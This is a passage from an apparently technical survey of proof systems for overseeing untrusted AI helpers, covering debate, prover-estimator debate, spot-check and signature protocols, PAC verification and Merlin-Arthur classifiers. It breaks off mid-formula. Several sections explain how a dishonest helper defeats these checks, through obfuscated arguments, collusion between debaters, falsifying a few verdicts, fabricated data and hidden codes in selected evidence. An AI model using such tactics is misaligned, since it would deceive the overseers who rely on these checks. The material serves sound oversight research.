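An observer can use interactive proofs only if someone can define "correct" exactly, which nobody can do for many of the questions people ask AI systems. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks "what is my next meeting?" and is told that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. They argue that no algorithm can define either correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system, and that usefulness is harder to define because only a user can judge it.

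The formal model takes the standard for a good answer as given. It includes a yes-or-no test φ, which an answer passes if it is both helpful and harmless, but it doesn't specify who decides. Users, developers and regulators may each have a different φ in mind. This is enough for writing definitions, but an observer couldn't run the sum-check protocol on φ, because the protocol needs a formula and the model doesn't provide one.

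### Judgement as an oracle

Theorists get round this by splitting the task into a program that everyone can read and a source of verdicts that the program can consult but nobody can look inside. They call the source an oracle and the whole an oracle-aided computation. The oracle may be a person, a laboratory experiment or a database. It is separate from the helper, and the observer trusts it. (Villa and colleagues use "AIOracle" for the AI system itself, which is the helper here.)

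Suppose a company has an AI system draft a contract with 1,000 clauses. A short program sends each clause to a lawyer, who replies "sound" or "unsound", and accepts the contract if all 1,000 are sound. The lawyer's verdicts are the only difficult part. The program's result is written Cᴼ(x), where C is the program, O is the lawyer and x is the contract. The observer wants to know this result while asking the lawyer far fewer than 1,000 questions.

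An answer counts as correct if it matches what the program returns when given this lawyer's verdicts. If the lawyer always overlooks a certain kind of flaw, even a perfect proof system will confirm a contract that is bad because of that flaw.

A proof system relativizes if it still works when the computation, the helper and the observer can all consult any given oracle. Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall argued in 2025 that a result on interactive proofs has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The usual proof that interactive proofs can verify every problem in PSPACE does not relativize, because its sum-check protocol needs a formula that the observer can evaluate at random numbers. No such formula exists for a lawyer's verdict, and a lawyer can't judge a clause whose text has been replaced with random numbers.

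### One verdict that changes the result

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that no general method of this kind can save the observer much work. A succinct argument is an interactive proof that takes far less time to check than the computation takes to run, and only has to be sound against helpers with limited computing power. The oracle in their theorem is a random function (ROM stands for "random oracle model"), so its answer to one question reveals nothing about its answers to others.

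Suppose clause 612 of the contract is unsound and the rest are sound. A dishonest helper can behave exactly as an honest one would if clause 612 were sound too. The observer will notice a difference only if it asks the lawyer about clause 612, and nothing in the conversation points to that clause. If the unsound clause is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, an observer that asks k questions finds it with probability at most k/1,000. To accept sound contracts at least 95% of the time and unsound ones at most 5% of the time, the observer therefore needs at least 900 questions. If it may err one time in three, it still needs at least 334.

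The usual remedy is to restate the claim so that an error shows up in many places. This is impossible when correctness depends on a lawyer's judgement, because neither the helper nor the observer can restate the lawyer's thinking.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle, and a random function is about the least helpful oracle possible. A real lawyer's verdicts follow patterns that an observer might exploit. But to ask few questions, the observer must assume something more about the helpers, the computation or the oracle, and researchers have tried all three.

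### Two opposed helpers

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which a second helper tries to refute the first. If the first helper claims that the contract is sound, the second names a clause it considers unsound, and the observer asks the lawyer about that clause alone. An honest first helper wins because the lawyer will approve any clause its opponent names. A dishonest one loses if its opponent is honest and can find the bad clause. The observer needs one verdict from the lawyer instead of 1,000 because the opponent searches for the bad clause.

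Longer computations need several rounds. Suppose a program takes a million steps. The first helper states the result and what the program had computed by the halfway point, and the opponent chooses the half that it says contains an error. They keep halving the disputed part until, after 20 rounds, a single step is left, which the observer can check with at most one question to the oracle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about a large software change that narrows to one function, then to one library call, and finally to which version of the library is in use, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

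Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a polynomial-time observer can use debate to settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. Interactive proofs with a single helper can settle the same problems, but only the debate result relativizes, meaning that it still holds when every machine involved is given the same oracle.

Chen and colleagues doubt that the assumptions are realistic. The two helpers must have a real incentive to oppose each other, they must be equally able, and one must be truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei themselves noted that this last condition depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. The observer also can't confirm from the debate that the helpers are opponents. If they are colluding, the second can challenge a clause it knows is sound, and the observer will accept the contract.

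### Flaws that neither helper can find

The 2018 theorem assumes that both helpers have unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when their computing power is limited. A dishonest helper breaks an easy question into hard ones, so that both helpers know the argument contains a flaw but neither can find it.

The standard example is a number x that is the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest helper claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers up to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but the opponent would have to factor x to know which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If the opponent picks an interval at random, it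 is wrong nine times out of ten. Each chosen interval is then divided into ten again, so the opponent would have to guess right about 300 times in a row to reach the factor.

An observer could run the Miller–Rabin test itself, so this question doesn't need a debate. The danger is that obfuscated arguments could also win debates about questions the observer can't settle alone. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments, so a dishonest helper might learn to use them because they win.

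Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded in 2024 with doubly-efficient debate, which drops the recursion. The helper must write out its complete argument in steps a human could judge. An honest helper can then always win with a feasible amount of computation. In the software example, though, the helper would have to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance, which is the work recursion was meant to avoid.

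### Estimating instead of finding

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion and gives the opponent an easier job. The first helper is the prover. The second, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be right. In outline, the debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is "yes".
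2. The prover bets that this probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the main claim, and the bet pays the difference. If the estimator said 0.9 before and the new figure is 0.6, a bet on "too high" earns 0.3 on average and a bet on "too low" loses 0.3.
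4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 with that subclaim as the main claim and higher stakes.
5. In the last round, a human verdict takes the place of the estimator's new probability.

The prover also receives a small payment at the start, which is larger the more its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability.

In the example of the ten intervals, the estimator can treat it as certain that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. This fits its earlier estimate that x is certainly not prime, so a bet against that estimate earns nothing. Whichever interval the prover picks, the claim about it is probably true, in which case the estimator's 90% probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to at most one point, so a prover that also can't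 find the flaw can earn very little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that holds down the prover's average winnings in this way, using only moderately more computation than the prover. On average, the prover can't tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth, which is a version of the indistinguishability that Dwork and colleagues defined for predictions about patients. The proof builds the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but training still has to find it. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split its claims into few parts.

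To be sure of winning, an honest prover must know the right answer to every subclaim, and its argument must be stable. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the resulting answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. Without stability, a dishonest estimator could spread one large error over many subclaims so that each looks almost right.

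If the main claim needs all q subclaims to be true, ρ equals q, the worst possible value. Suppose all of them are true and the estimator makes a random one false. Each subclaim is then wrong with probability 1/q, but the main claim is certainly wrong. ρ is lower for claims that rest on a broad body of evidence. If two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, the claim that most studies do so has ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

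The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. Suppose each claim has three subclaims, all of them true. If a claim needs only a majority of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 1.5, and over five rounds ρ^d is about 7.6. If it needs all three, ρ is 3 and ρ^d is 243, which is also the number of claims at the bottom of the tree.

Only the guarantee for honest provers depends on stability. If an argument is unstable, a true claim may lose, but a false one still does badly on average. (The first version of the paper defined stability by conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's own probability of error instead.) The guarantee concerns average payoffs during training. If the conditions hold and training reaches the right equilibrium, the prover answers nearly all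 questions correctly. But an observer can't tell from the outcome of a single debate whether to believe that answer.

### One helper and a result that tolerates errors

Chen and colleagues use no opponent and instead assume that the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the program asks the lawyer whether each of the 1,000 clauses is standard, and returns "mostly standard" if more than half are. If the share of standard clauses is always above 60% or below 40%, the program is 5%-robust, because changing 50 answers can't move the count across 500.

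The observer can then rely on spot checks:

1. The helper runs the program and lists every question to the lawyer with its answer. It sends the observer a short fingerprint of the list, made with a cryptographic hash function. From then on it can reveal any entry and prove that the entry was on the list, but it can't feasibly change one.
2. The helper proves that it has a list that matches the fingerprint and with which the program returns the claimed result. The lawyer's answers are now part of the data, so this is an ordinary computation, and a known protocol by Joe Kilian gives a proof that is quick to check.
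3. The observer picks 2/ε entries at random, here 40. The helper reveals them, and the observer puts the same questions to the lawyer.
4. The observer accepts if all the answers match.

If more than 5% of the list is wrong, the chance that all 40 checks miss the errors is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If 5% or less is wrong, the claimed result is still true because the program is robust. With 90 checks, the risk of accepting a false result falls below 1%, however long the contract is.

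Some programs choose their questions based on earlier verdicts, so one wrong verdict can change many later questions. The definition of robustness therefore requires the result to hold despite the altered verdicts and all their effects on later questions.

The spot-check protocol is sound only against helpers that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against helpers with unlimited computing power. If the questions come in d levels, each of which may depend on earlier levels, the observer needs on the order of d/ε verdicts. The observer's running time also grows with εℓ + 1/ε, where ℓ is the number of questions the program asks. For a million questions, this sum is at least 2,000 for any ε.

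In the formal protocol, the honest helper consults the lawyer about every clause to make its list, which saves the observer's time but not the lawyer's. The lawyer saves time only if the helper can predict the verdicts, as a capable AI system hopefully could. The predictions must be very accurate. If they are right for 99% of clauses, all 40 sampled answers match the lawyer's verdicts only 67% of the time, so the observer would reject a third of good contracts. A lawyer who gives different verdicts on the same clause on different days would cause further false alarms.

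Robustness is unnecessary if the oracle has enough mathematical structure. Suppose its answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial, which anyone can evaluate at any point, including points that don't correspond to a real question. The helper commits to a polynomial G that encodes the program's questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. It proves that the program returns the claimed result with these questions and answers. The observer then picks a random point u, has the helper reveal G(u) and F(u), and uses a single oracle query to check whether the oracle's value at G(u) is F(u).

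If even one answer on the helper's list is wrong, F differs from the true polynomial. With 1,000 questions and an oracle of degree 10, the two agree at no more than 10,000 points, out of about 3 × 10³⁸ if the numbers have 128 bits. One question is therefore almost always enough to detect a single wrong answer among the thousand.

This method is useless for human judgement because it relies on answers about random points on a polynomial, which no lawyer can give. It suits databases better, because a standard construction turns any database into a polynomial of low degree. But finding the polynomial's value at a random point generally requires reading the entire database, and the observer has to trust whoever does this. Chen and colleagues see the method as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

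### Signed verdicts

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) modify the oracle so that it returns each answer with a digital signature on the question and the answer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A lawyer or physician would sign their verdicts, a laboratory would sign its measurements, and tamper-resistant hardware could sign a database's answers.

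The helper runs the program, collects the signed answers and proves to the observer that it has a complete record in which every signature is valid and the program returns the claimed result. Checking such a record is again an ordinary computation, so the observer can verify the proof quickly without consulting the oracle. To deceive the observer, the helper would have to forge a signature. The method works for every oracle-aided computation, however fragile its result, provided that collision-resistant hash functions exist. These are functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output, and cryptographers generally assume that they exist.

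The lawyer still has to read and sign all 1,000 clauses. Even a helper that predicts every verdict perfectly can't use its predictions in place of the signed verdicts, because it can't produce the lawyer's signature. Signatures therefore help most when verdicts exist but the observer can't obtain them itself, or when many observers want to check the same result. They do little for a developer whose problem is the cost of human judgement.

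In the model, the oracle also always gives the same answer to the same question, but people are not always consistent. If a lawyer approves a particular bad clause on 5% of readings, a helper that submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one valid signature. To prevent this, the signer would have to record each answer and repeat it when the helper asks the same question again.

### When the data are secret

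Chiesa and colleagues introduced signatures to protect confidential data. In one example, an AI system uses an employee's medical records to assess whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that a physician's judgement supports the conclusion but has no right to see the records. In another example, a company claims that its secret drug molecule passes certain laboratory tests, and a possible partner wants proof of this without learning the molecule's structure.

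A proof is zero-knowledge if the observer learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Chiesa and colleagues prove that some oracle-aided computations have no zero-knowledge proof, even if the observer may take much longer to check the proof than the computation itself takes. Their theorem also rules out proofs with a weaker kind of privacy, where the observer may learn something about the secret but can't recover all of it.

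The proof uses a simplified version of the drug example. There are 2ᵐ possible molecules and m tests, and every result is an independent coin toss. The claim is that some molecule passes all m tests, and the secret is which one. An observer can't realistically find such a molecule by trial. With m = 50, a thousand attempts have less than a one in a trillion chance of finding one.

In one possible world, no molecule passes every test. A second world is the same except that a molecule w, chosen at random, passes them all. A dishonest helper in the first world can pick w, make up its test results and send exactly the messages that an honest helper would send in the second. The observer should reject the claim in the first world and accept it in the second, but it can tell the worlds apart only by having w tested. It has to know what w is to request that test, so w can't stay secret from the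 observer.

Adding an opponent doesn't help. If both helpers know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the observer. If only the first helper knows it, the opponent and the observer together are in the same position as the single observer in the proof, so they learn w. Spot checks can also leak the secret, since a question about whether a molecule binds to its target contains the molecule's structure.

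If the answers are signed, the observer can confirm a test result without requesting the test, so the argument no longer applies. The helper gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has a suitable record, and the observer sees neither the questions nor the answers. The physician who signs the answers does see the questions, so the employee has to trust the physician with the records. The program must also check whose records they are, because otherwise the helper could show the physician a healthy stranger's records.

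### A contract that one clause can ruin

All these methods take the lawyer's verdicts as the standard of truth. They differ in what else the observer relies on:

| Method | What the observer also trusts | Lawyer's verdicts for 1,000 clauses | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | One helper is honest and can find any flaw | 1 | Collusion, or a flaw that neither helper can find |
| Prover-estimator debate | Training has produced a good estimator | 1 per debate, over many debates | Unstable arguments, which make true claims lose |
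| Spot checks | The result is robust, and the cryptography holds | 40 if ε is 5% | A result that depends on a few verdicts |
| Signed verdicts | The signer is careful and keeps the key secret | 1,000, none of them requested by the observer | A stolen key, or a signer who gives inconsistent verdicts |

Suppose 999 of the contract's 1,000 clauses are harmless and one gives all the company's patents to the other party. The program that requires every clause to be sound is robust only for ε below 0.1%, so the formula 2/ε gives more than 2,000 spot checks, while the lawyer could read the whole contract in 1,000. An observer that made only 40 checks would find the harmful clause about 4% of the time.

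Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That protects against occasional human mistakes, but not against the dishonest helper in this example. With five lawyers per clause, the program asks 5,000 questions, and the helper can change the result by falsifying only three answers, all about the patent clause. That is 0.06% of the answers, down from 0.1% with one lawyer. With more lawyers, the share falls towards 0.05%.

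Prover-estimator debate has the same weakness in another form. If the prover splits the contract into ten parts and keeps splitting each part into ten, it reaches a single clause in three rounds. Every part has to be sound, so ρ is 10 and ρ^d is 1,000. A useful signal therefore takes on the order of as many debates as there are clauses. Ordinary debate needs only one verdict if an honest opponent spots the clause that gives away patents. That is a reasonable hope if the clause does so openly, but less so if it does so only in combination with definitions scattered through the document. With signatures, the lawyer finds the clause by reading everything.

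Chen and colleagues defend robustness by arguing that people make mistakes, so a result that a few verdicts could overturn means little. This argument is persuasive when the verdicts are many small pieces of evidence for one conclusion, as in a review of drug studies. It is much less persuasive for contracts, their leading example, where a company can lose its patents over a single clause, even if lawyers are unreliable. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust, and what an observer can do when nobody can write the program because nobody knows which questions to ask the lawyer.

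## Learning from an untrusted helper

When nobody can write a program that defines the right answer, people often learn a rule from examples instead. Suppose a clinic wants to predict from a blood test which patients need treatment. Its examples are pairs (x, y) from an unknown distribution D, where x is a reading and y is 1 if the patient turned out to need treatment. A hypothesis h is a rule that predicts y from x, and its error L(h) is the probability that it is wrong about a new pair from D. A hypothesis class H is the set of rules under consideration, such as "treat everyone whose reading is at least t" for every cut-off t. The class may not contain a perfect rule, so the usual goal, called agnostic learning, is to come close to the lowest error in the class, L(H): L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε. This takes on the order of d/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension, the measure of a class's flexibility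 introduced earlier. The class of single cut-offs has d = 1, and the class of rules with a separate cut-off for each of 1,000 patient groups has d = 1,000.

Suppose a company offers the clinic a finished rule. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, define PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification for this situation. The observer has a random sample from D and talks to the helper, then either outputs a hypothesis or rejects. Completeness means that with an honest helper, there is a probability of at least 1 − η that the observer outputs a hypothesis that meets the agnostic goal. Soundness means that with any helper, even one that knows D completely and has unlimited computing power, there is a probability of at most η that the observer outputs a hypothesis that misses the goal.

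The clinic can estimate the rule's own error by trying it on fresh patients. By the earlier calculation with Hoeffding's inequality, 738 patients are enough to come within five percentage points, however complicated the rule is. Suppose the error is 15%. That is excellent if the blood test carries little information, but poor if another rule in the class is wrong for only 3% of patients. To find out which, the clinic has to know L(H), which depends on every rule in the class. If the clinic knows in advance that some rule in the class is perfect, it only has to check that the company's rule makes almost no errors, which takes the same number of patients whether d is 1 or a billion.

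### Proving that no rule does much better

Goldwasser and colleagues have the helper prove a lower bound on L(H) with a certificate of loss. Suppose the company's cut-off is 50. Of all patients, 8% have readings below 50 but need treatment, and another 8% have readings of 50 or more but don't need it. Any cut-off at or below 50 treats the second group, and any cut-off at or above 50 misses the first. The clinic therefore only has to check these two percentages to confirm that every cut-off has an error of at least 8%, and that the company's error of 16% is at most twice the lowest possible.

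For a single cut-off this saves nothing, because learning the cut-off is just as cheap. The saving comes with d patient groups that each have their own cut-off:

1. The helper sends d cut-offs and a certificate for each group. Together, the certificates state what share of all patients falls into each of 2d categories, such as "group 7, low reading, needs treatment". Everybody else forms one more category.
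2. The observer estimates the error of the cut-offs on fresh patients.
3. It sorts more fresh patients into the 2d + 1 categories and tests whether the stated shares are right.
4. It accepts if the shares pass the test and the measured error is at most about twice the lower bound that they imply.

Step 3 takes only about √d patients because the observer doesn't estimate the shares one by one. For example, suppose somebody claims that a die with a million faces is fair, but half of its faces never come up. In 5,000 rolls, a fair die produces 12 or 13 pairs of equal rolls on average, while this one produces about 25. The observer can therefore reject the claim without learning which faces are missing, which would take on the order of a million rolls.

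Ignoring logarithmic factors, the observer needs on the order of √d/ε⁶ patients, compared with d/ε² for learning. Even a learner that accepts twice the lowest error needs about d/log d. The honest helper needs on the order of d³, because the test may reject a list of shares that is slightly inaccurate. Because of the ε⁶ factor, the protocol saves data only when d is very large. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, d must be above 100 million.

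### How much data the observer can save

In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2026) give a better protocol for rules that answer "yes" on up to d intervals of a line. The helper cuts the line into d/ε pieces, each holding an ε/d share of the population, and reports how common each label is in each piece. The observer tests this coarse description against its own sample and works out a good rule from it. Using the coarse description loses little accuracy, because d intervals have at most 2d end points, and the pieces containing them hold at most 2ε of the population. The observer needs on the order of √d/ε^2.5 examples and gets the full agnostic guarantee, not just twice the lowest error. With ε = 0.1, this is fewer examples than learning without the helper requires once d is above 10 (again ignoring constants).

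Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, reduce the number of examples needed to √d/ε², which is optimal. In their general method, the helper describes the whole distribution, and the observer checks only that every rule in the class has about the same error on the described distribution as on the real one. The description can be wrong in any way that doesn't noticeably change any of these errors. They also give a protocol for rules made of k separate rectangles, in which the observer needs on the order of k^(6/7) examples, multiplied by (log k)² in two dimensions. This is an improvement in theory, but if the logarithm is natural and the constant factor is 1, the two-dimensional bound falls below k only when k exceeds about 10²⁴.

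Mutreja and Shafer prove that no protocol can do better than √d/ε² for any class. The 2022 preprint of their paper gives a simple argument for the √d part. Take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose a fresh coin toss decides an input's label each time it comes up. Every rule then has an error of 50%, so the observer should accept whatever an honest helper offers. Now suppose instead that a single coin toss fixes each input's label permanently. Some rule in the class is then perfect. The observer can notice the difference only if the same input comes up twice in its sample. With a million inputs and a sample of 100, the chance of that is about 0.5%, and a 50% chance requires a sample of nearly 1,200. If no input repeats, a dishonest helper can act as if the labels were fresh coin tosses, and the observer will accept a rule that is wrong on about half of the inputs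 it hasn't seen.

For some classes, the observer can't save even that much. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class with 2d² inputs, in which every rule labels half of the inputs "yes" and the other half "no". They choose the rules at random, so that the "yes" halves of any two rules share at most three quarters of their inputs. Suppose that the correct label is always "yes". If all inputs are equally common, every rule has an error of 50%, and the observer has to accept one of them. If only the inputs in one rule's "yes" half occur, that rule has no error. A sample much smaller than d almost never contains a repeat, so it looks the same in both cases, and a dishonest helper can pretend that all inputs are equally common.

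The same small sample also fits the "yes" halves of many other rules. The observer would have to choose one rule that is nearly right for all of them, which is impossible because they overlap so little. The observer therefore needs on the order of d examples, while learning takes about d log d, so verification saves at most a logarithmic factor. The proof applies only to observers that must choose a rule from the class, because otherwise "always yes" would be a perfect answer here.

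### Checking an analysis instead of a rule

Many algorithms work well in practice but aren't guaranteed to come close to the best rule. Mutreja and Shafer therefore also define verification relative to a particular algorithm, requiring the observer's result to be nearly as good as the algorithm's average result. One of their examples amounts to choosing a small set of towns so that nearly every road has an end in one of them. A simple algorithm finds a set at most twice the smallest possible size, and often does better. The helper sends a map, and the observer checks it against a random sample of roads, then runs the algorithm on the map. With n towns and a fixed limit on the number of roads per town, the observer needs to sample on the order of √n roads, compared with n without help.

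The saving can be larger if the observer waits until the analysis is over. Suppose an analyst asks T questions about what share of a population has some property, choosing each question in light of the earlier answers. Answering them all accurately generally takes a sample of on the order of √T people, because questions that depend on earlier answers can reflect chance patterns in the sample. Once the questions and answers are fixed, the observer can check them all against one fresh sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, 3,501 people are enough to check a million answers to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and 6,264 are enough for a trillion.

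*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) has a protocol with the same division of labour. For k questions with precision τ, the honest helper needs about √k/τ² samples and the observer about log(k)/τ², but the observer has to repeat the algorithm's computation. A protocol in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) instead reduces the observer's computation but not the data it needs. The observer collects as many examples as learning requires and sends them to the helper, which returns a hypothesis and an interactive proof that no other hypothesis does much better on those examples.

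### Weaker access to data

An observer may also have less informative data than the helper. Goldwasser and colleagues consider functions of n bits that are combinations of a few parities, where a parity records whether certain bits contain an odd number of ones. Decision trees of moderate size are roughly of this kind. The helper can look up the function's value at any input, while the observer sees only random examples. Researchers believe it is infeasible to learn such functions from random examples without help.

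The observer runs a known learning algorithm that requires lookups and asks the helper to do them. It includes some inputs from its own sample among the requests, and the helper can't tell which. If the helper lies often enough to hide a parity of weight τ, the observer catches it in each round with probability at least τ/(4n). With n = 100 and τ = 0.1, the chance of missing such a helper falls below 5% after about 12,000 rounds. Occasional lies may go unnoticed, but the algorithm tolerates them because it takes majority votes.

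*Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (Caro, Eisert and colleagues, 2024) studies quantum helpers and quantum data. Suppose an observer must tell from copies of a quantum state whether it is pure or completely random. A device that measures two copies together needs only a constant number of copies. A device that measures one copy at a time needs on the order of the square root of the state's dimension, which is about 34 million for 50 quantum bits. The paper proves that exchanging ordinary, non-quantum messages with a better-equipped helper doesn't reduce this number. A dishonest helper can send the reports that an honest one would send about a random state, and the observer could have generated those reports without a helper. But if the observer and helper can exchange quantum states, the observer can gain a lot on several specific problems.

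### Wrong answers chosen by an adversary

Kriķis (1998), in *Learning from Different Teachers and Imperfect Queries*, studies an observer that tries to learn a rule exactly by asking questions. In a membership query, the observer names a case and asks for its correct label. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete rule, and the reply is "yes" or a counterexample, a case the proposed rule gets wrong. Replies to equivalence queries are always truthful, but an adversary may falsify the answers to membership queries about up to ℓ cases of its choice.

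The harm from wrong answers depends on whether a repeated question gets the same wrong answer. If each answer is wrong independently and less than half the time, the observer can repeat the question and take the majority answer. Repetition doesn't help if the wrong answer is always the same. If an adversary varies its answers, the observer can tell from two conflicting answers that at least one is wrong, but not which. Such an adversary is never harder to deal with than a consistent one, because the observer can record the first answer to each question and ignore later ones.

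Kriķis proves that an observer can learn any rule that joins combinations of conditions with "or" and never uses "not", even when the helper's lies are consistent. For example, the rule might be to treat patients who have a rash or who have both fever and cough, while the helper falsely says that fever alone requires treatment.

1. The observer proposes "treat nobody". The counterexample is a patient with fever, cough and headache, who needs treatment.
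2. The observer removes one symptom at a time and asks whether the patient would still need treatment. Without the headache, the answer is yes. Without the cough as well, the helper lies and says yes. Without the fever, the answer is no. So the observer adopts "treat fever".
3. It proposes this rule. The counterexample is a patient with fever and headache, who doesn't need treatment. The observer deletes the rule and records that neither symptom requires treatment, alone or together.
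4. It consults this record before it asks anything else, so the lie about fever can't mislead it again.

If the rule has m combinations of n possible symptoms, the observer receives at most m + ℓ(n + 1) counterexamples and makes at most n(n + 1)/2 membership queries after each. With m = 5, n = 20 and ℓ = 3, the limits are 68 counterexamples and 14,280 membership queries. If the helper instead says "I don't know" in the three cases where it would have lied, an algorithm by Robert Sloan and György Turán needs only 9 equivalence queries and 160 membership queries.

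Kriķis also proves a more general result for kinds of rule that can include a few exceptions without becoming much larger. A decision tree with n yes-or-no features, for example, needs at most n extra branching points for each exception. If an observer can learn rules of this kind from truthful answers, it can also learn them from a helper that lies about a few cases, because the helper's answers are truthful about a slightly different rule, the real one with a few exceptions. In all these results, learning takes more work as the number of lies grows, so a helper that lies about a large share of the 2ⁿ possible cases can still make learning infeasible.

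The observer can recover from the helper's lies only because the replies to equivalence queries are truthful. Kriķis compares these queries to checking a hypothesis against nature. In practice, an observer would test the rule on random cases. If the helper also answered the equivalence queries, it could say "yes" to the first wrong rule the observer proposed.

### Data that the helper does not control

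The clinic's fresh patients, the hidden inputs in the parity protocol and the truthful counterexamples all give the observer some data that the helper does not control. The clinic needs such data because it knows the distribution of patients only through samples. An interactive proof about two graphs doesn't need it, because the observer already has both graphs.

Suppose the clinic has no patients of its own and relies on the company's records. In one possible world, the 30-world, a cut-off of 30 is wrong for 5% of patients, and no cut-off does better. In another, the 60-world, a cut-off of 30 is wrong for 40% of patients, and a cut-off of 60 is wrong for only 5%. The clinic is in the 60-world, but the company wants to sell it the cut-off of 30. The company makes up records that follow the distribution of the 30-world and answers every further question as an honest company in the 30-world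 would.

Everything the clinic sees then has the same distribution in both worlds, so the clinic accepts with the same probability in both. If it accepts an honest company's offer in the 30-world at least 95% of the time, it accepts the false one in the 60-world just as often. More records, better questions or a faster computer would not help. A proof that the company had run a good learning algorithm correctly on the records wouldn't help either, since the company making the false offer could do that too. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise note that general methods for delegating computation can't detect skewed training data.

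Now give the clinic 20 randomly chosen patients of its own. It tries the cut-off of 30 on them and accepts if there are at most three errors. It then accepts 98.4% of the time in the 30-world and 1.6% of the time in the 60-world. (This exposes a false claim about the rule's own error. If the company were honest about that but hid a better rule, the clinic would also need a certificate of loss.)

The company must not know the 20 patients' results before it makes its offer. If it knew them and the clinic were buying separate cut-offs for 1,000 patient groups, the company could choose cut-offs that suited those 20 patients but were wrong for most others. An observer can safely show the helper its sample in advance only if the sample is large enough that every rule in the class has about the same error on the sample as in the population. A sample of that size is also large enough to learn from.

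## Explanations and evidence selected by the helper

A helper can also point to evidence and leave the conclusion to the observer. It selects part of the input, such as one corner of an X-ray or two sentences of a long contract, and the observer classifies the whole input from that part alone. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, show how the observer can classify accurately even when the selected parts don't contain good evidence.

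Suppose every photo shows either a boat or an island, and every photo contains both sea and sky. The helper shows a patch of sea if there is a boat and a patch of sky if there is an island. An observer trained together with this helper learns the code and is right every time. Sea is equally common in both classes, so a patch of sea is evidence of a boat only because the helper chose to show it. Such a code can arise without anyone intending it, because training rewards the pair only for right answers. It would get a perfect score on the measure δ, which compares a receiver's error before and after an explanation.

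### A second helper that tries to mislead

Wäldchen and colleagues add an adversary, Morgana. Merlin selects a part of the photo, called a feature, to convince the observer, Arthur, of the true class, while Morgana selects one to convince Arthur of the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know who sent the feature and may answer "don't know". This Merlin-Arthur classifier is a prover-verifier game, a type of training that researchers have also applied to language models.

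Morgana exploits the code by showing the sky in a photo of a boat, which makes the observer answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, the observer has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to show a piece of the boat, which Morgana can't find in a photo of an island.

With two classes, the definitions are:

- **Completeness:** in each class, the observer gives the right answer from Merlin's feature with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
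- **Soundness:** in each class, the observer gives the wrong class from Morgana's feature with probability at most ε_s. "Don't know" doesn't count as an error here.

Both are weaker than in an interactive proof, because they are averages over photos and the soundness error concerns one particular Morgana. In return, anyone with labelled test photos can measure them.

The observer has to judge each feature separately, because a code can still work in a debate, where the observer sees both helpers' evidence at once. Suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers, with (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on in class A and (3, 2), (5, 4), (7, 6) and so on in class B. Merlin shows the smaller number and its position, and the observer picks the larger of the pairs that fit. For (3, 4), Merlin shows the 3, which fits (3, 2) and (3, 4), so the observer correctly picks (3, 4). If Morgana adds the 4, only (3, 4)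 fits, so the observer is still right. If the observer saw only the 4, it would pick (5, 4), which is in the wrong class.

### How much a feature reveals

The precision of a feature is the share of photos containing it that belong to the same class as the photo it came from. Let p be the average precision of Merlin's features, and H the uncertainty about the class beforehand, which is 1 bit if both classes are equally common. The average information that a feature gives about the class is at least

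H − H_b(p), where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

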